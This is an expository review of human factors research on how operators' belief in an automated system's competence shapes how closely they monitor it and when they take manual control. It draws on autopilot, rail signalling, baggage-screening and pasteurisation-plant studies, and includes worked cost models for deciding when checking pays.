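# How the perceived competence of automation affects monitoring and the choice of manual control

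## What operators do with automation, and what competence means

In supervisory control, a person oversees an automatic system and steps in when needed. Airline pilots do this once the autopilot is on, as do operators in process plants and rail signalling centres, drivers of partly automated cars, and people who hand tasks to AI agents. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) uses Sheridan and Hennessy's (1984) definition of the job as "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes" that otherwise run automatically. Much of the research on supervisory control, which is part of human factors (the study of how people work with machines), concerns whether operators who think an automatic system is good at its job watch it less, and whether they are slower to take back control.

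A pilot in cruise, with the autopilot holding altitude and heading, has two separate decisions to make. One is how much to monitor, meaning how often to look at the autopilot or at independent instruments to see whether it is working correctly. The other is whether to take manual control. Two pilots may both leave the autopilot engaged for the whole flight, even though one checks it every few seconds and the other hardly checks it at all. But a pilot who never checks will seldom discover a reason to take over, so a failure to monitor is often recorded as a failure to intervene.

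Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* cites two accidents in which operators did not intervene. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for many hours before it ran aground. A crew might fail to intervene because it never checked the system or because it checked and thought all was well, and these failures would need different remedies. In Drzakowski's simulation of airport security, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could choose to use an automatic screener. The study separated the decision to use the screener from the decision to check it for errors, either of which participants could get wrong.

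Operators can sometimes take partial control from automation. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reproduces a well-known scale with ten levels of automation. At level four the computer suggests one course of action, at level six it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level ten it acts without involving the person. Some designs also permit small interventions. The rail signallers observed in *Understanding Is Key* (Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, 2018) could disable the automation on one section of track, or set a single route before the automation did, and leave everything else running.

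### Belief, attitude and behaviour

Perceived competence is an operator's belief about how well the automation performs a given task. Reliability is the measured share of cases in which the automation performs correctly. The operator's belief may be wrong, and it does not affect reliability. The everyday sense of "reliable" can also mislead here because, as Balfe and colleagues point out, a system can be free of mechanical failure and still make poor decisions. For example, an autopilot that never breaks down can accurately follow a route that was entered incorrectly.

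Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They place it in a sequence borrowed from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived competence is one of the beliefs that shape trust. Reliance, which means leaving a task to the automation instead of doing it or checking it oneself, is a behaviour. An operator may trust a controller but not rely on it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than doing the job. Reliance also depends on self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task manually. An operator who thinks highly of the automation may still think more highly of their own ability.

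Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust differently, as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Their definition is the most widely used in research on organisations. But it makes an operator who insists on checking seem distrustful almost by definition, which leaves little to find out about whether trust reduces monitoring. Lee and See's definition allows that question to be settled by observation.

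In a 1997 paper that gave the field much of its vocabulary, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on automation misuse, and the opposite, rejecting automation that would have helped, disuse. Complacency is narrower and means monitoring the automation less than its risk of failure warrants. The definition compares what an operator does with what the situation calls for, although the word suggests a contented state of mind. Moray, Inagaki and Parasuraman, whose scheme Kelly and colleagues report, call operators complacent if they sample a display less often than the best strategy demands and sceptical if they sample it more often. They coined "eutactic" for operators who sample it exactly as often as that strategy demands.

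Vigilance is readiness to detect rare events over a long period of watching. It differs from monitoring because a person can keep looking but become less vigilant. For example, a pilot may glance at the altimeter as regularly in the sixth hour of a flight as in the first, but no longer take in what it shows.

How closely operators monitor automation doesn't depend only on how competent they think it is. A captain whose autopilot is landing the aircraft in fog may believe, correctly, that it will do the job better than any human pilot. The captain still watches every instrument down to the runway, because a failure at that height would leave only a few seconds to act and could kill everyone aboard. In cruise, the captain has the same confidence in the autopilot but checks the instruments less often, because there is usually time to recover from a failure.

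Short-Term Conflict Alert, a tool that warns air traffic controllers when aircraft are getting dangerously close, is a case in the other direction. Controllers knew it had reliability problems, yet according to Kelly and colleagues they came to accept it and rely on it. The reviewers explain this by saying that controllers will trust a tool whose limits they understand and whose benefits they can see.

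Misplaced reliance on automation can lead to omission and commission errors. An omission error is missing an event because the automation did not signal it, as when oil pressure falls, no alert sounds, and nobody notices the gauge. A commission error is following a wrong automated instruction despite contradictory information, as when a crew shuts down an engine because of a false fire warning while every gauge shows the engine running normally. Both can result from automation bias, which is using an automated cue instead of searching for information oneself. Mosier and Skitka later studied this bias in experiments.

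### Barber's three kinds of competence

"Competent" can mean several things. Writing in 1983 about trust between people, the sociologist Bernard Barber held that those who trust expect the natural and moral order to persist, others to perform their roles with technical competence, and those with responsibilities towards them to put others' interests before their own. He divided technical competence into expert knowledge, technical facility and everyday routine performance. A good surgeon has all three: an understanding of the body that helps when the anatomy differs from the scan, skill with the instruments, and the ability to get through an ordinary list of operations week after week without slips.

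Bonnie Muir applied this analysis to machines in papers of 1987 and 1994, based on her doctoral research in Neville Moray's group at Toronto. As Jieun Lee recounts, Muir combined Barber's idea of competence with Jens Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based. Skill-based behaviour is practised action that needs no deliberate thought. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored procedure. In knowledge-based behaviour, no procedure fits, so the person reasons from an understanding of the system. With these categories, one can ask which kinds of performance a machine can supply, which is more useful than asking vaguely whether it is competent. A conventional autopilot can supply a great deal of skill-based and rule-based performance, but very little reasoning about situations its designers did not foresee.

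Muir also crossed Barber's expectations with a theory of how trust develops between romantic partners, by Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985). In that theory people first learn that a partner's acts are predictable, then come to see the partner as dependable by disposition, and finally have faith that goes beyond the evidence. Applied to a machine's technical competence, the sequence runs like this:

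| Basis of the expectation | What the operator expects of the machine |
|---|---|
| Predictability | Its behaviour is predictable |
| Dependability | It has a dependable nature |
| Faith | It will continue to be dependable in the future |

Muir proposed that an operator's trust in an unfamiliar machine would grow in this order. She and Moray later tested the scheme in a simulated plant. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), they found that operators' ratings of trust rested mainly on perceived competence, which is why it deserves so much attention. Muir's practical advice was largely aimed at helping operators judge competence accurately, by training them to understand how the system works and showing them the limits of its performance.

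The last row of the table applies to unusual tasks. An operator who has watched an autopilot through a thousand smooth cruises has good evidence about how it will handle the next one, but may have to rely on faith alone about what it will do when ice blocks an airspeed sensor.

It is often reasonable to infer a person's expertise from a good record on routine work. A surgeon who has done a thousand routine operations, for example, has probably picked up knowledge that will help with an unusual one. A machine's routine record doesn't give the same assurance. Balfe and colleagues observe that automation may have only one of Barber's kinds of competence and still do its own task satisfactorily. It may perform everyday routine tasks well without any expert knowledge, in which case even ten thousand faultless hours in normal conditions are very weak evidence of how it will perform outside them.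 An operator therefore needs to judge the automation separately on routine tasks, meaning cases of a kind it handles often, and on unusual tasks, which are rare, disrupted or outside its normal conditions.

Calibration is the match between perceived competence and actual reliability, and it too can differ between overall performance and particular tasks. Suppose an automatic controller gets 99% of 900 routine cases right and 60% of 100 unusual ones. It is then right in 951 of the 1,000 cases, or about 95%. An operator who believes the controller is right 95% of the time is almost perfectly calibrated overall, but that belief is 35 percentage points too high for the unusual cases, which account for 40 of the 49 failures.

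This operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much trust changes when the automation's capability changes. Specificity is how much trust attaches to a particular function, mode or time instead of to the system as a whole.

Miscalibration is hard to diagnose from behavior alone. In *Trust in Vehicle Technology*, Walker, Stanton and Salmon discuss a study of Munich taxis in which drivers with antilock brakes braked more sharply and had more accidents than drivers without them. They treat it as a case of over-trust, in which the drivers believed the brakes could do more than they actually could. Gerald Wilde, whose account of the study they use, thought that drivers aim at a fixed level of risk and respond to any gain in safety by driving faster or following more closely. If Wilde is right, the drivers may have judged their brakes quite accurately.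 Distinguishing between these explanations would require measuring what the drivers believed separately from how they drove.

### Measuring monitoring and perceived competence

Gaze is the most direct measure of monitoring. An eye tracker records where a person looks, how often they look back at a display and how long they look at it, but not whether they took anything in. Researchers can also log the information an operator calls up or uses. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, John Lee (1992) examined the information operators used to control a simulated pasteurisation plant. He also calculated transition probabilities, the chance that an operator who has just consulted one item will turn to a particular other item next. These describe the pattern of checking as well as its amount.

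Balfe and colleagues watched signallers for 90 minutes each and sorted what they did into monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating and quiet time. They coded monitoring as active if the signaller was sitting up and passive if the signaller was sitting back. The scheme is practical in a real control room, where a researcher may only be able to watch and code behaviour, but it has limitations. It counted monitoring only when the signaller was doing nothing else, so a look at the screens during a phone call was coded as communication. Also, the most intent watching, with a hand on the trackerball, was very common when signallers were waiting for the right moment to step in. At those times they had already decided to intervene, which is different from checking on the automation.

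Many experiments use an easier measure. They make the automation fail and count the failures that the operator misses. Moray objected in 1999 that missed faults cannot show complacency, because even an operator who samples the displays at the best possible rate will miss some. Kelly and colleagues endorse this argument. For example, if a fault shows for ten seconds and the operator looks once every thirty, the operator will miss about two faults in three. Whether one look in thirty seconds is too few depends on how common faults are, how serious they are and what else needs attention. An operator may also miss a fault while looking straight at the display, because of a lapse of vigilance.

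Perceived competence is a belief, so researchers mostly have to ask operators how competent they think the automation is. If researchers inferred this belief from how little operators check the automation, they could not then use it to explain the checking. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) calls for research that connects the trust people report with what they do, including whether they accept, check or reject a system's outputs.

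Researchers usually measure trust in automation with rating scales. Muir and Moray's had separate items for competence, predictability, dependability, faith, responsibility and reliability. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, thought such lists relied too much on their makers' theories, so they started from ordinary language. They had 120 students rate how closely 96 words were related to trust or distrust. The ratings for trust and distrust were almost exact opposites, with correlations of about −0.95, so the researchers treated the two as ends of a single dimension. After another study, in which participants compared pairs of words, they grouped the words into 12 clusters and used these to write a questionnaire. Such a scale measures the level of trust but does not isolate the belief about competence, and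 a score of five out of seven does not correspond to any particular reliability.

An operator's estimate of how often the automation fails can be compared with its actual failure rate. If an operator says that the automation will get 90 cases in 100 right and it gets 80, the estimate is ten percentage points too high. Riley (1994) defined trust as the operator's subjective probability that the automation's next action will be correct, which is close to what perceived competence means here. The weakness of such estimates is that people may never have thought about their equipment in percentages, and may give a number only because a researcher asks for one.

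Whatever format they use, researchers learn how operators rate automation on unusual tasks only if they ask. Balfe and colleagues used separate questionnaire dimensions for competence at the system's own tasks, robustness under varied circumstances, and faith that the system would cope with situations new to it. If a questionnaire has only one item for competence, a signaller who thinks the automation is excellent in normal running but hopeless in a disruption has to average the two judgments.

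## How much checking a competent machine deserves

Operators may have good reason to check an automatic system less as their opinion of it rises. Checking takes time, and if the system seldom errs, almost all of that time is spent confirming correct work. A check is worth making only if its average benefit outweighs the time and effort it takes.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that the automation has made an error on a job, d the chance that a check would catch the error, L the loss if the error passes, and c the cost of checking. A check prevents a loss of L with probability p × d, so it pays when

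p × d × L > c

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error takes an hour to fix. Checking then saves time on average only if the automation's error rate, p, is above 1 ÷ (0.8 × 60), or about 2.1%. An operator who thinks the rate is lower than that has good reason not to check. But operators cannot observe p directly, so they have to act on the automation's perceived competence.

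*When Should Users Check?* (2025) applies similar reasoning to AI agents doing multi-step tasks, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. In its model of an image-editing task, the best schedule was for the user to confirm nearly every step if the agent got 70% of steps right or fewer. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% a single confirmation at the end was enough. The differences are this large because errors compound. With no checks, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 3% of the time if each step is 70% reliable.

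An operator can also choose how long to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a check as a search in which the chance that an error remains unfound falls exponentially with time. In its main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, and wastes ten hours if missed. Checking then saves time on average once the error rate exceeds 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, from under a minute per job at an error rate of 1% to about 12 minutes at 10%.

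An error therefore goes undetected in 0.85% of jobs in both cases. If the operator checks optimally, better automation makes the work faster but no more accurate, until the automation is good enough to need no checking. This exact result depends on the exponential search curve, and Lijo found that it does not hold with other curves.

The same model shows why over-trust can feel efficient. If the true error rate is above 8.5%, an operator who believes it is a tenth of that finishes each job about 12 minutes sooner. But the extra errors lose so much time later that the total loss is 33.5 minutes a job. An operator who believes the rate is ten times its true value loses only about seven minutes.

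The person who checks a machine's work may not bear the full consequences of its errors. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh their own effort against their own stake in the result, which differs from their institution's stake. It shows that such workers may delegate more and check less than the institution would like, even with accurate beliefs and no bias. In the one-minute example, suppose the operator personally loses only six of the 60 minutes lost to an error. The threshold for checking then rises from 2.1% to 20.8%. A researcher who saw this operator skip checks at an error rate of 15% might conclude that the operator overestimated the automation, when the operator knew the rate exactly but had too little at stake to make checking worthwhile.

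### One opinion of two kinds of work

The calculation so far uses a single error rate. Suppose instead that 98 of every 100 jobs are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and two are unusual, with an error rate of 20%. A one-minute check prevents an average loss of 9.6 minutes on an unusual job but only about 14 seconds on a routine one, so the operator should check only the unusual jobs.

An operator with one overall opinion of the automation cannot do this. In 100 jobs, the automation averages 0.49 errors on routine work and 0.40 on unusual work, a pooled error rate of 0.89%. That is well under the 2.1% threshold, so the operator never checks anything.

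| Policy, per 100 jobs | Minutes spent checking | Errors that pass | Total expected cost in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0.89 | 53.4 |
| Check only unusual jobs | 2 | 0.57 | 36.2 |
| Check everything | 100 | 0.18 | 110.7 |

This operator's overall opinion is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which jobs are worth checking. Telling the operator to be more careful in general would not help, because 98 of every 100 additional checks would go to routine jobs, where the effort of checking outweighs the benefit. Checking nothing is the better policy for someone who can't tell the two kinds of job apart.

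### What a clean record proves

Operators gain experience of unusual jobs very slowly, which makes it hard to learn both error rates from experience. After 500 jobs in the proportions above, an operator will have seen about 490 routine jobs and ten unusual ones. Suppose the automation got all 500 right. If its true error rate on one type of job is p, the chance of k successes in a row on that type is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

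For the routine jobs the bound is about 0.6%, far below the threshold for checking. For the unusual jobs it is about 26%. The bound is an upper limit, so the automation may be much better than that, but the record cannot rule out errors in one in four unusual jobs. Automation that gets 20% of unusual jobs wrong, as in the example, would still complete ten of them without a mistake about 11% of the time. If the operator pools all 500 successes, the bound is again 0.6%, but it applies to the unusual jobs only if they are no harder than the others, which is what the operator needs to find out.

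It would take 143 unusual jobs without an error to bring the upper bound below 2.1%, or about 7,150 jobs in all if two in every 100 are unusual. Lijo, who uses the same formula to work out when people can stop reviewing AI drafts, adds that the drafts counted towards the total must be of the same kind as those that will go unreviewed, and that someone has to audit every one of them. Without that audit, an error that nobody caught counts as a success. If checks catch only 80% of errors, ten apparently clean unusual jobs leave an upper bound of 32% instead of 26%. An operator who has stopped checking learns only from errors that come to light in some other way.

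Success on routine tasks can still be evidence of how automation will handle unusual ones if it handles both by the same means. For example, a program that routes trains by their current positions may route a late train as well as a punctual one. A program that follows a stored timetable may do equally well on a normal day but fail once trains run out of order, so the two programs could have identical records until then.

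Lee and See write that trust in automation can rest on three kinds of information: its past performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. A clean record is information about performance. An operator who also knows the process and purpose can recognize tasks the automation can't handle before it fails at them. But Lee and See point out that people also infer process from performance, so a long record of success on routine tasks may lead an operator to believe the program works in a more sophisticated way than it does.

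### Missed faults and the charge of complacency

Even an operator who followed the best policy in the worked example would miss 0.57 of every 0.89 errors the automation makes, or 64%. An observer who counted only the misses might call this operator complacent. In a 2000 paper, Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used a stricter test, which was whether the operator looked less often than the best strategy requires. They also objected to the blame the word "complacent" implies, writing that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by the consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*).

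In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) modelled the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation where automation handled one of several tasks. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the model's optimum. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the automation's good performance had made them complacent.

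In this model the best sampling strategy did not depend on how reliable the automation was, whereas in the simple rule above the value of a check rises in proportion to the error rate. The optimum therefore depends a good deal on how the modeller sets up the costs. A laboratory optimum may also assume error rates that the experimenter knows and the participants don't. Someone who has seen twenty minutes of faultless automation may be monitoring sensibly given that evidence, yet still check less often than would be best given the faults to come.

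Another reply to Moray and Inagaki is to compare two groups of operators, which doesn't require knowing the optimal rate of monitoring. If both groups have the same workload and the same faults to find, and the group with the more consistent automation misses more of them, then consistency has affected their monitoring. Experiments that vary reliability use this comparison. It is good evidence that the automation's record changes what operators do, but it cannot show that the group that monitored less was wrong to do so.

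Lee and See describe a study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) that used a questionnaire meant to measure a tendency to complacency. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

Operators can also miss more faults with automation than without it for reasons unrelated to how highly they rate it. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) draw on their study of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others. Even readers who said they mistrusted the software could make more errors with it, and Alberdi and colleagues conclude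 that complacency did not explain the increase.

They suggest several mechanisms instead. More sensitive software usually produces more false prompts, and a reader who has to rule out each one has less time to search the rest of the image. A reader may also become less willing to act without a prompt, waiting to see whether one appears for a mildly suspicious feature that would have led them to recall the patient if they were working without the software. Alberdi and colleagues also cite a proposal by Wickens and Dixon that busy operators know an aid is unreliable but rely on it anyway to save their attention for other tasks.

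### Attention that moves elsewhere

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) is the best-known attempt to bring these findings together, and it centres on attention. Parasuraman and Manzey count monitoring as complacent only if it falls below some standard and the shortfall has an observable effect on performance. In their account, operators usually have several tasks to attend to, and they tend to give less attention to one that a machine is handling well. High and consistent reliability, a heavy workload and some traits of the operator strengthen this tendency. The operator may then look at the raw data less often, or look at it without taking much in.

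Because the automation usually works, operators who monitor it less closely usually see no harm and learn to monitor it even less. A failure can reverse this process, but only if the operator notices it. Parasuraman and Manzey think automation bias arises through a process that overlaps with this one.

In both the attentional account and the rational one, operators check less as the automation proves reliable. But in the attentional account they need not decide to check less. Their attention drifts to where there is more to do, and it may not return when the stakes change. Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also report that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If operators were merely calculating, an instruction that changed their estimate of p or L should change their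 behaviour. But an instruction to "be careful" may not change either estimate, so its failure does not rule out calculation.

In an experiment by Lijo, reviewers decided how much to check by something close to pure calculation. They were language models, so the result is no direct evidence about people. Each reviewer checked a financial brief drafted by another model, and was told the cost of looking up a figure and the cost of letting an error through. At these costs, a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When reviewers were truthfully told that the rate was 2%, three quarters of them checked nothing, and at 10% or more all of them checked every line. When the true rate was 30% but Lijo told the reviewers that it was 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. Every reviewer that looked up a line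 exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so belief about the drafter affected only whether they looked.

### Why people who look still miss rare faults

People become worse at detecting something as it becomes rarer, even while they are searching for it. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues brought it into laboratory research on visual search. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and found that drivers are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

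Untrained observers may miss 40% or more of targets when no more than one image in ten contains a target, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. Targets are often much rarer at work than in these laboratory searches. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts their prevalence in cancer screening and airport baggage checks at well below 1%.

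This means that d in the checking rule falls as automation improves, because a check is less likely to catch an error when errors are rare. In the worked example, if d falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the threshold for checking rises from 2.1% to 2.8%. If operators missed 95% of errors, as some baggage screeners do with targets, the threshold would be 33%, and even the unusual jobs would not be worth checking.

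Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates two reasons for missing a target. An observer may have low sensitivity, meaning targets and harmless items look much alike to them, or a conservative criterion, meaning they need strong evidence before reporting a target. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* found slightly lower sensitivity when targets were rare, but a far larger shift in the criterion.

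Some of that shift is reasonable. To make as few mistakes as possible, an observer should report an error only if what they see is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely to occur with an error as without one, where p is the probability of an error. In the worked example, this ratio is 199 for routine jobs, where p is 0.5%, and 4 for unusual jobs, where p is 20%. An operator who applies the pooled rate of 0.89% to every job will use a ratio of about 111, and so require evidence about 28 times stronger than necessary on the unusual jobs. An operator with a single good opinion of the automation may therefore see the symptoms of a fault and dismiss them, even if they look at every job.

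Attempts to counter the effect have mostly failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having two people search together. Detection improved only when they inserted bursts of trials with common targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, prevalence had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted, although people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal.

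*Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect in dynamic search* attributes missed rare targets in moving displays to how strong a signal must be before it registers as worth attention, rather than to people giving up too soon. Moving displays are closer than static ones to what many operators watch. If this explanation is right, keeping operators at the screen for longer will do little good.

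In most of these studies, people searched pictures without help from a machine, so they had no automation to form an opinion about. The targets were rare either because an experimenter made them rare or because they are rare in that job. A fault in very reliable automation is also a rare target, so it is reasonable to expect a similar effect, but the studies do not measure how large it would be in a control room.

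### Noticing that a task is unusual

An operator who checks only the unusual jobs has to know which ones they are. Some are easy to recognise, such as when a signaller gets a call saying that a line is blocked. Others look routine until somebody examines them. For instance, a partly iced sensor may keep giving plausible readings.

Recognising unusual jobs also takes time. In the worked example, checking only those jobs saves 17.2 minutes per 100 jobs compared with checking nothing, or about ten seconds a job. If it takes longer than that to tell whether a job is unusual, the operator would do better to check nothing. The saving also shrinks in proportion to the share of unusual jobs the operator misses, so someone who recognises only half of them saves at most 8.6 minutes per 100 jobs.

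The operator must notice that a task is unusual before deciding to check it, but the automation's competence has led them to pay less attention. Lee and See say that well-adjusted trust should change when the situation changes what the automation can do, not only after it has failed. Operators can adjust their trust this way only if they are following the situation. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that people often do the reverse, relying more on AI advice when tasks are harder and less predictable, even though the AI is less accurate on those tasks, and scrutinising its output less when work is complex or time is short.

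*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave people the tasks that the designers "cannot think how to automate", which are often the unusual ones. The operator has to monitor a system that nearly always works and step in under conditions they have had little practice handling.

Random checks do not require anyone to recognise unusual tasks, but in the worked example 98 of every 100 checks would be of routine jobs. A designer could instead have the automation flag jobs it may not be able to handle. The operator would then depend on the automation to recognise its own limits, and a good record on routine work is also weak evidence that it can.

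## Ratings of competence and the amount of monitoring in simulated plants

Many of the early experiments on trust and monitoring used a computer simulation of a milk pasteurisation plant. Muir and Moray's operators ran one, and John Lee used a similar one for his 1992 dissertation. Jieun Lee later reprogrammed the simulation to repeat Muir and Moray's work.

In her version, raw milk collects in a main vat, and a pump sends it through a heater to a three-way valve. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to an output vat. Cooler milk returns to the main vat, and hotter milk burns and goes to waste. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the main vat, because an empty vat crashes the plant.

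Operators set the flow and temperature of the heating steam by hand. They can run the pump by hand, typing in a target rate, or switch it to automatic, which matches the pump's rate to the flow of milk into the plant. An operator who chooses automatic can watch the pump closely or ignore it.

The experimenter can make the pump respond wrongly to its target, make its display show the wrong rate, or both. Each error can be constant (always 10% too high) or variable (changing at random). Since the pump and the display can each be accurate, constantly wrong or variably wrong, there are nine versions of the plant. Each operator worked four runs in every version, knowing only that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective in some of them.

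After each run, the operators rated the pump by marking a series of 100-millimetre lines. For competence, they rated how far the pump performed its function properly and produced the requested flow rates. For responsibility, they rated how far it did the task it was designed for and maintained the volume of milk in the system. A pump that always delivers 10% too much is not competent in this sense, but an operator who notices the error can request 9% less and keep the volume steady.

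### Trust and any sign of incompetence

In two experiments reported in *Trust in automation. Part II*, Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust in automation mainly on its perceived competence. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and preferred manual control when they distrusted it. They monitored it less when they trusted it more.

That last result is direct evidence on whether people watch a machine less when they think well of it, but it comes from a small group. Jieun Lee describes her own 12 participants as an enlarged sample. She also reports that Muir and Moray's operators had the pump on automatic for only about 12% of the time in the experiment she repeated, so they were rating automation that they mostly chose not to use. Someone running a pump by hand has to look at it to control it, so a count of looks measures checking only if it leaves out those looks.

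Any sign of incompetence in the automation significantly reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A harmless mistake can reasonably lead someone to expect a harmful one, just as a misspelt name on a bank statement might prompt a customer to check the figures. An operator who raises their estimate of the error rate after seeing a small fault has a reason to check more.

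*The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM* (Yamani, 2025) describes a more recent experiment with a similar result, using a planning task for small urban aircraft. Participants trusted an aid less if it made errors, whether false alarms or misses, and their trust grew during the experiment only if the aid was perfect. However, the imperfect aids were wrong about 30% of the time, which Yamani calls unrealistic and which is more than a slight sign of incompetence.

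The fourth experiment in John Lee's dissertation examined monitoring more fully by tracking the information operators consulted. Operators monitored automation more often if they distrusted it, and some of their patterns of checking were associated with poor control of the plant. An operator can therefore check often and still control the plant poorly, by checking the wrong information or checking the right information in an unhelpful order.

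### What the failed replication tested

A public atlas of replication studies has one entry for *Trust in automation. Part II* and lists its outcome as "failed". The entry refers to an experiment by Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), reported in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and in more detail in Jieun Lee's thesis. All 12 participants were male students at the University of Tsukuba. Three let the main vat run out of milk and crashed the plant, so the analysis covers the other nine.

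| Muir and Moray's finding | Result in the replication |
|---|---|
| Competence predicts trust better than responsibility does | Responsibility was the better predictor in eight of the nine versions of the plant |
| Trust depends first on faith, then on dependability, then on predictability | Dependability was the best predictor at every stage |
| Errors in the pump and in its display both lower trust | Only the variable display error clearly did |
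| Operators who trust the automation use it more | Same direction, with a correlation of 0.31 |
| Operators who trust the automation monitor it less | No measure of monitoring |

The experimenters recorded the score, the number of manual adjustments to the pump and the share of time in automatic mode. None of these measures how often a person looked at the pump. The replication therefore neither confirmed nor contradicted the link between trust and monitoring, and the word "failed" does not apply to that link.

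The first replication attempt failed to reproduce findings about the make-up of trust, above all the order in which its supposed components become important. *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2020) therefore used the simulated plant again. Jieun Lee also ran a partial replication with engineering students. Dependability was again the best predictor of trust at most stages, but faith became the best predictor once participants felt they understood how all the subsystems worked.

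The results count less against the role of competence in trust than they first appear to. Ratings of competence still accounted for 62% of the variation in operators' trust in the pump, compared with 76% for ratings of responsibility, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.79. The responsibility questions also asked how well the pump did its job, so they partly measured perceived competence in the ordinary sense.

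Dependability has a similar problem. Operators were asked how far they could count on the pump to do its job, and their answers accounted for 86% to 92% of the variation in overall trust, depending on the stage. Operators may see little difference between counting on a pump and trusting it, so part of this relationship could come from asking nearly the same question twice.

Trust averaged about 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a variable error in the display. Errors in the pump's response had no clear effect on overall trust, perhaps because the participants did not recognise them. In interviews, nine of the 12 said they knew there were errors, but they could not tell pump errors from display errors. The replication also used a default pump rate of 20 litres per second, while the original plant's display showed 80, so a 10% error may have been only a quarter as large in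 absolute terms.

The correlation of 0.31 between trust and use also calls for caution, because its 324 pairs of observations are not independent. They come from nine people who each completed 36 runs. Three of the nine always ran the pump by hand and another three always left it on automatic, so use never changed for those six, however much their trust rose or fell. The pooled correlation must largely reflect differences between people, which makes it weaker evidence that an operator who comes to trust the pump will then use its automatic control more.

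### Using a machine and checking it

Operators in the dairy experiments could avoid a distrusted machine altogether, so it is hard to tell how closely they would check one they had to use. Drzakowski (2005), in *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring*, separated these decisions more sharply than planned. Students searched luggage for weapons and could at first choose whether to use an automatic screener. They used it so little, and disagreed with it so seldom, that Drzakowski made it switch on for every bag for about half of the 253 participants. The results on use come from the 129 who had a choice, and the results on monitoring from the 124 who did not.

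Participants had 20 minutes to clear or search as many bags as they could, and 30% of the bags contained a weapon. They gained 100 points for finding a weapon, lost 100 for missing one, and lost ten for each minute that passed. In half of the conditions, the screener was good: it was right 85% of the time and never broke down. In the other half it was poor: it was right 65% of the time and sometimes showed an error message instead of an answer. Participants heard about these qualities in training and rated their trust in the screener before and after the task.

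Trust before the task predicted how much people used the screener. The standardised coefficient was 0.32, meaning that expected use was 0.32 standard deviations higher when trust was one standard deviation higher. Trust before the task did not clearly predict monitoring. Drzakowski measured monitoring in two ways, as the share of bags on which a participant disagreed with the screener and as the number of correct disagreements relative to the number of mistakes it made. The coefficients were −0.12 and −0.15, and neither was statistically significant.

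The coefficients for trust after the task were much larger, at −0.54 and −0.36. Both are negative, meaning that people who ended with more trust had disagreed less, although the thesis's abstract describes the effect of trust on monitoring as positive.

A participant who had just caught the screener missing several guns would naturally give it a low rating, so the later ratings cannot show that trust reduced the checking. The earlier ratings avoid this problem, but the estimate is imprecise. For correct disagreements, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to just above zero, so the effect could be as large as the one on use.

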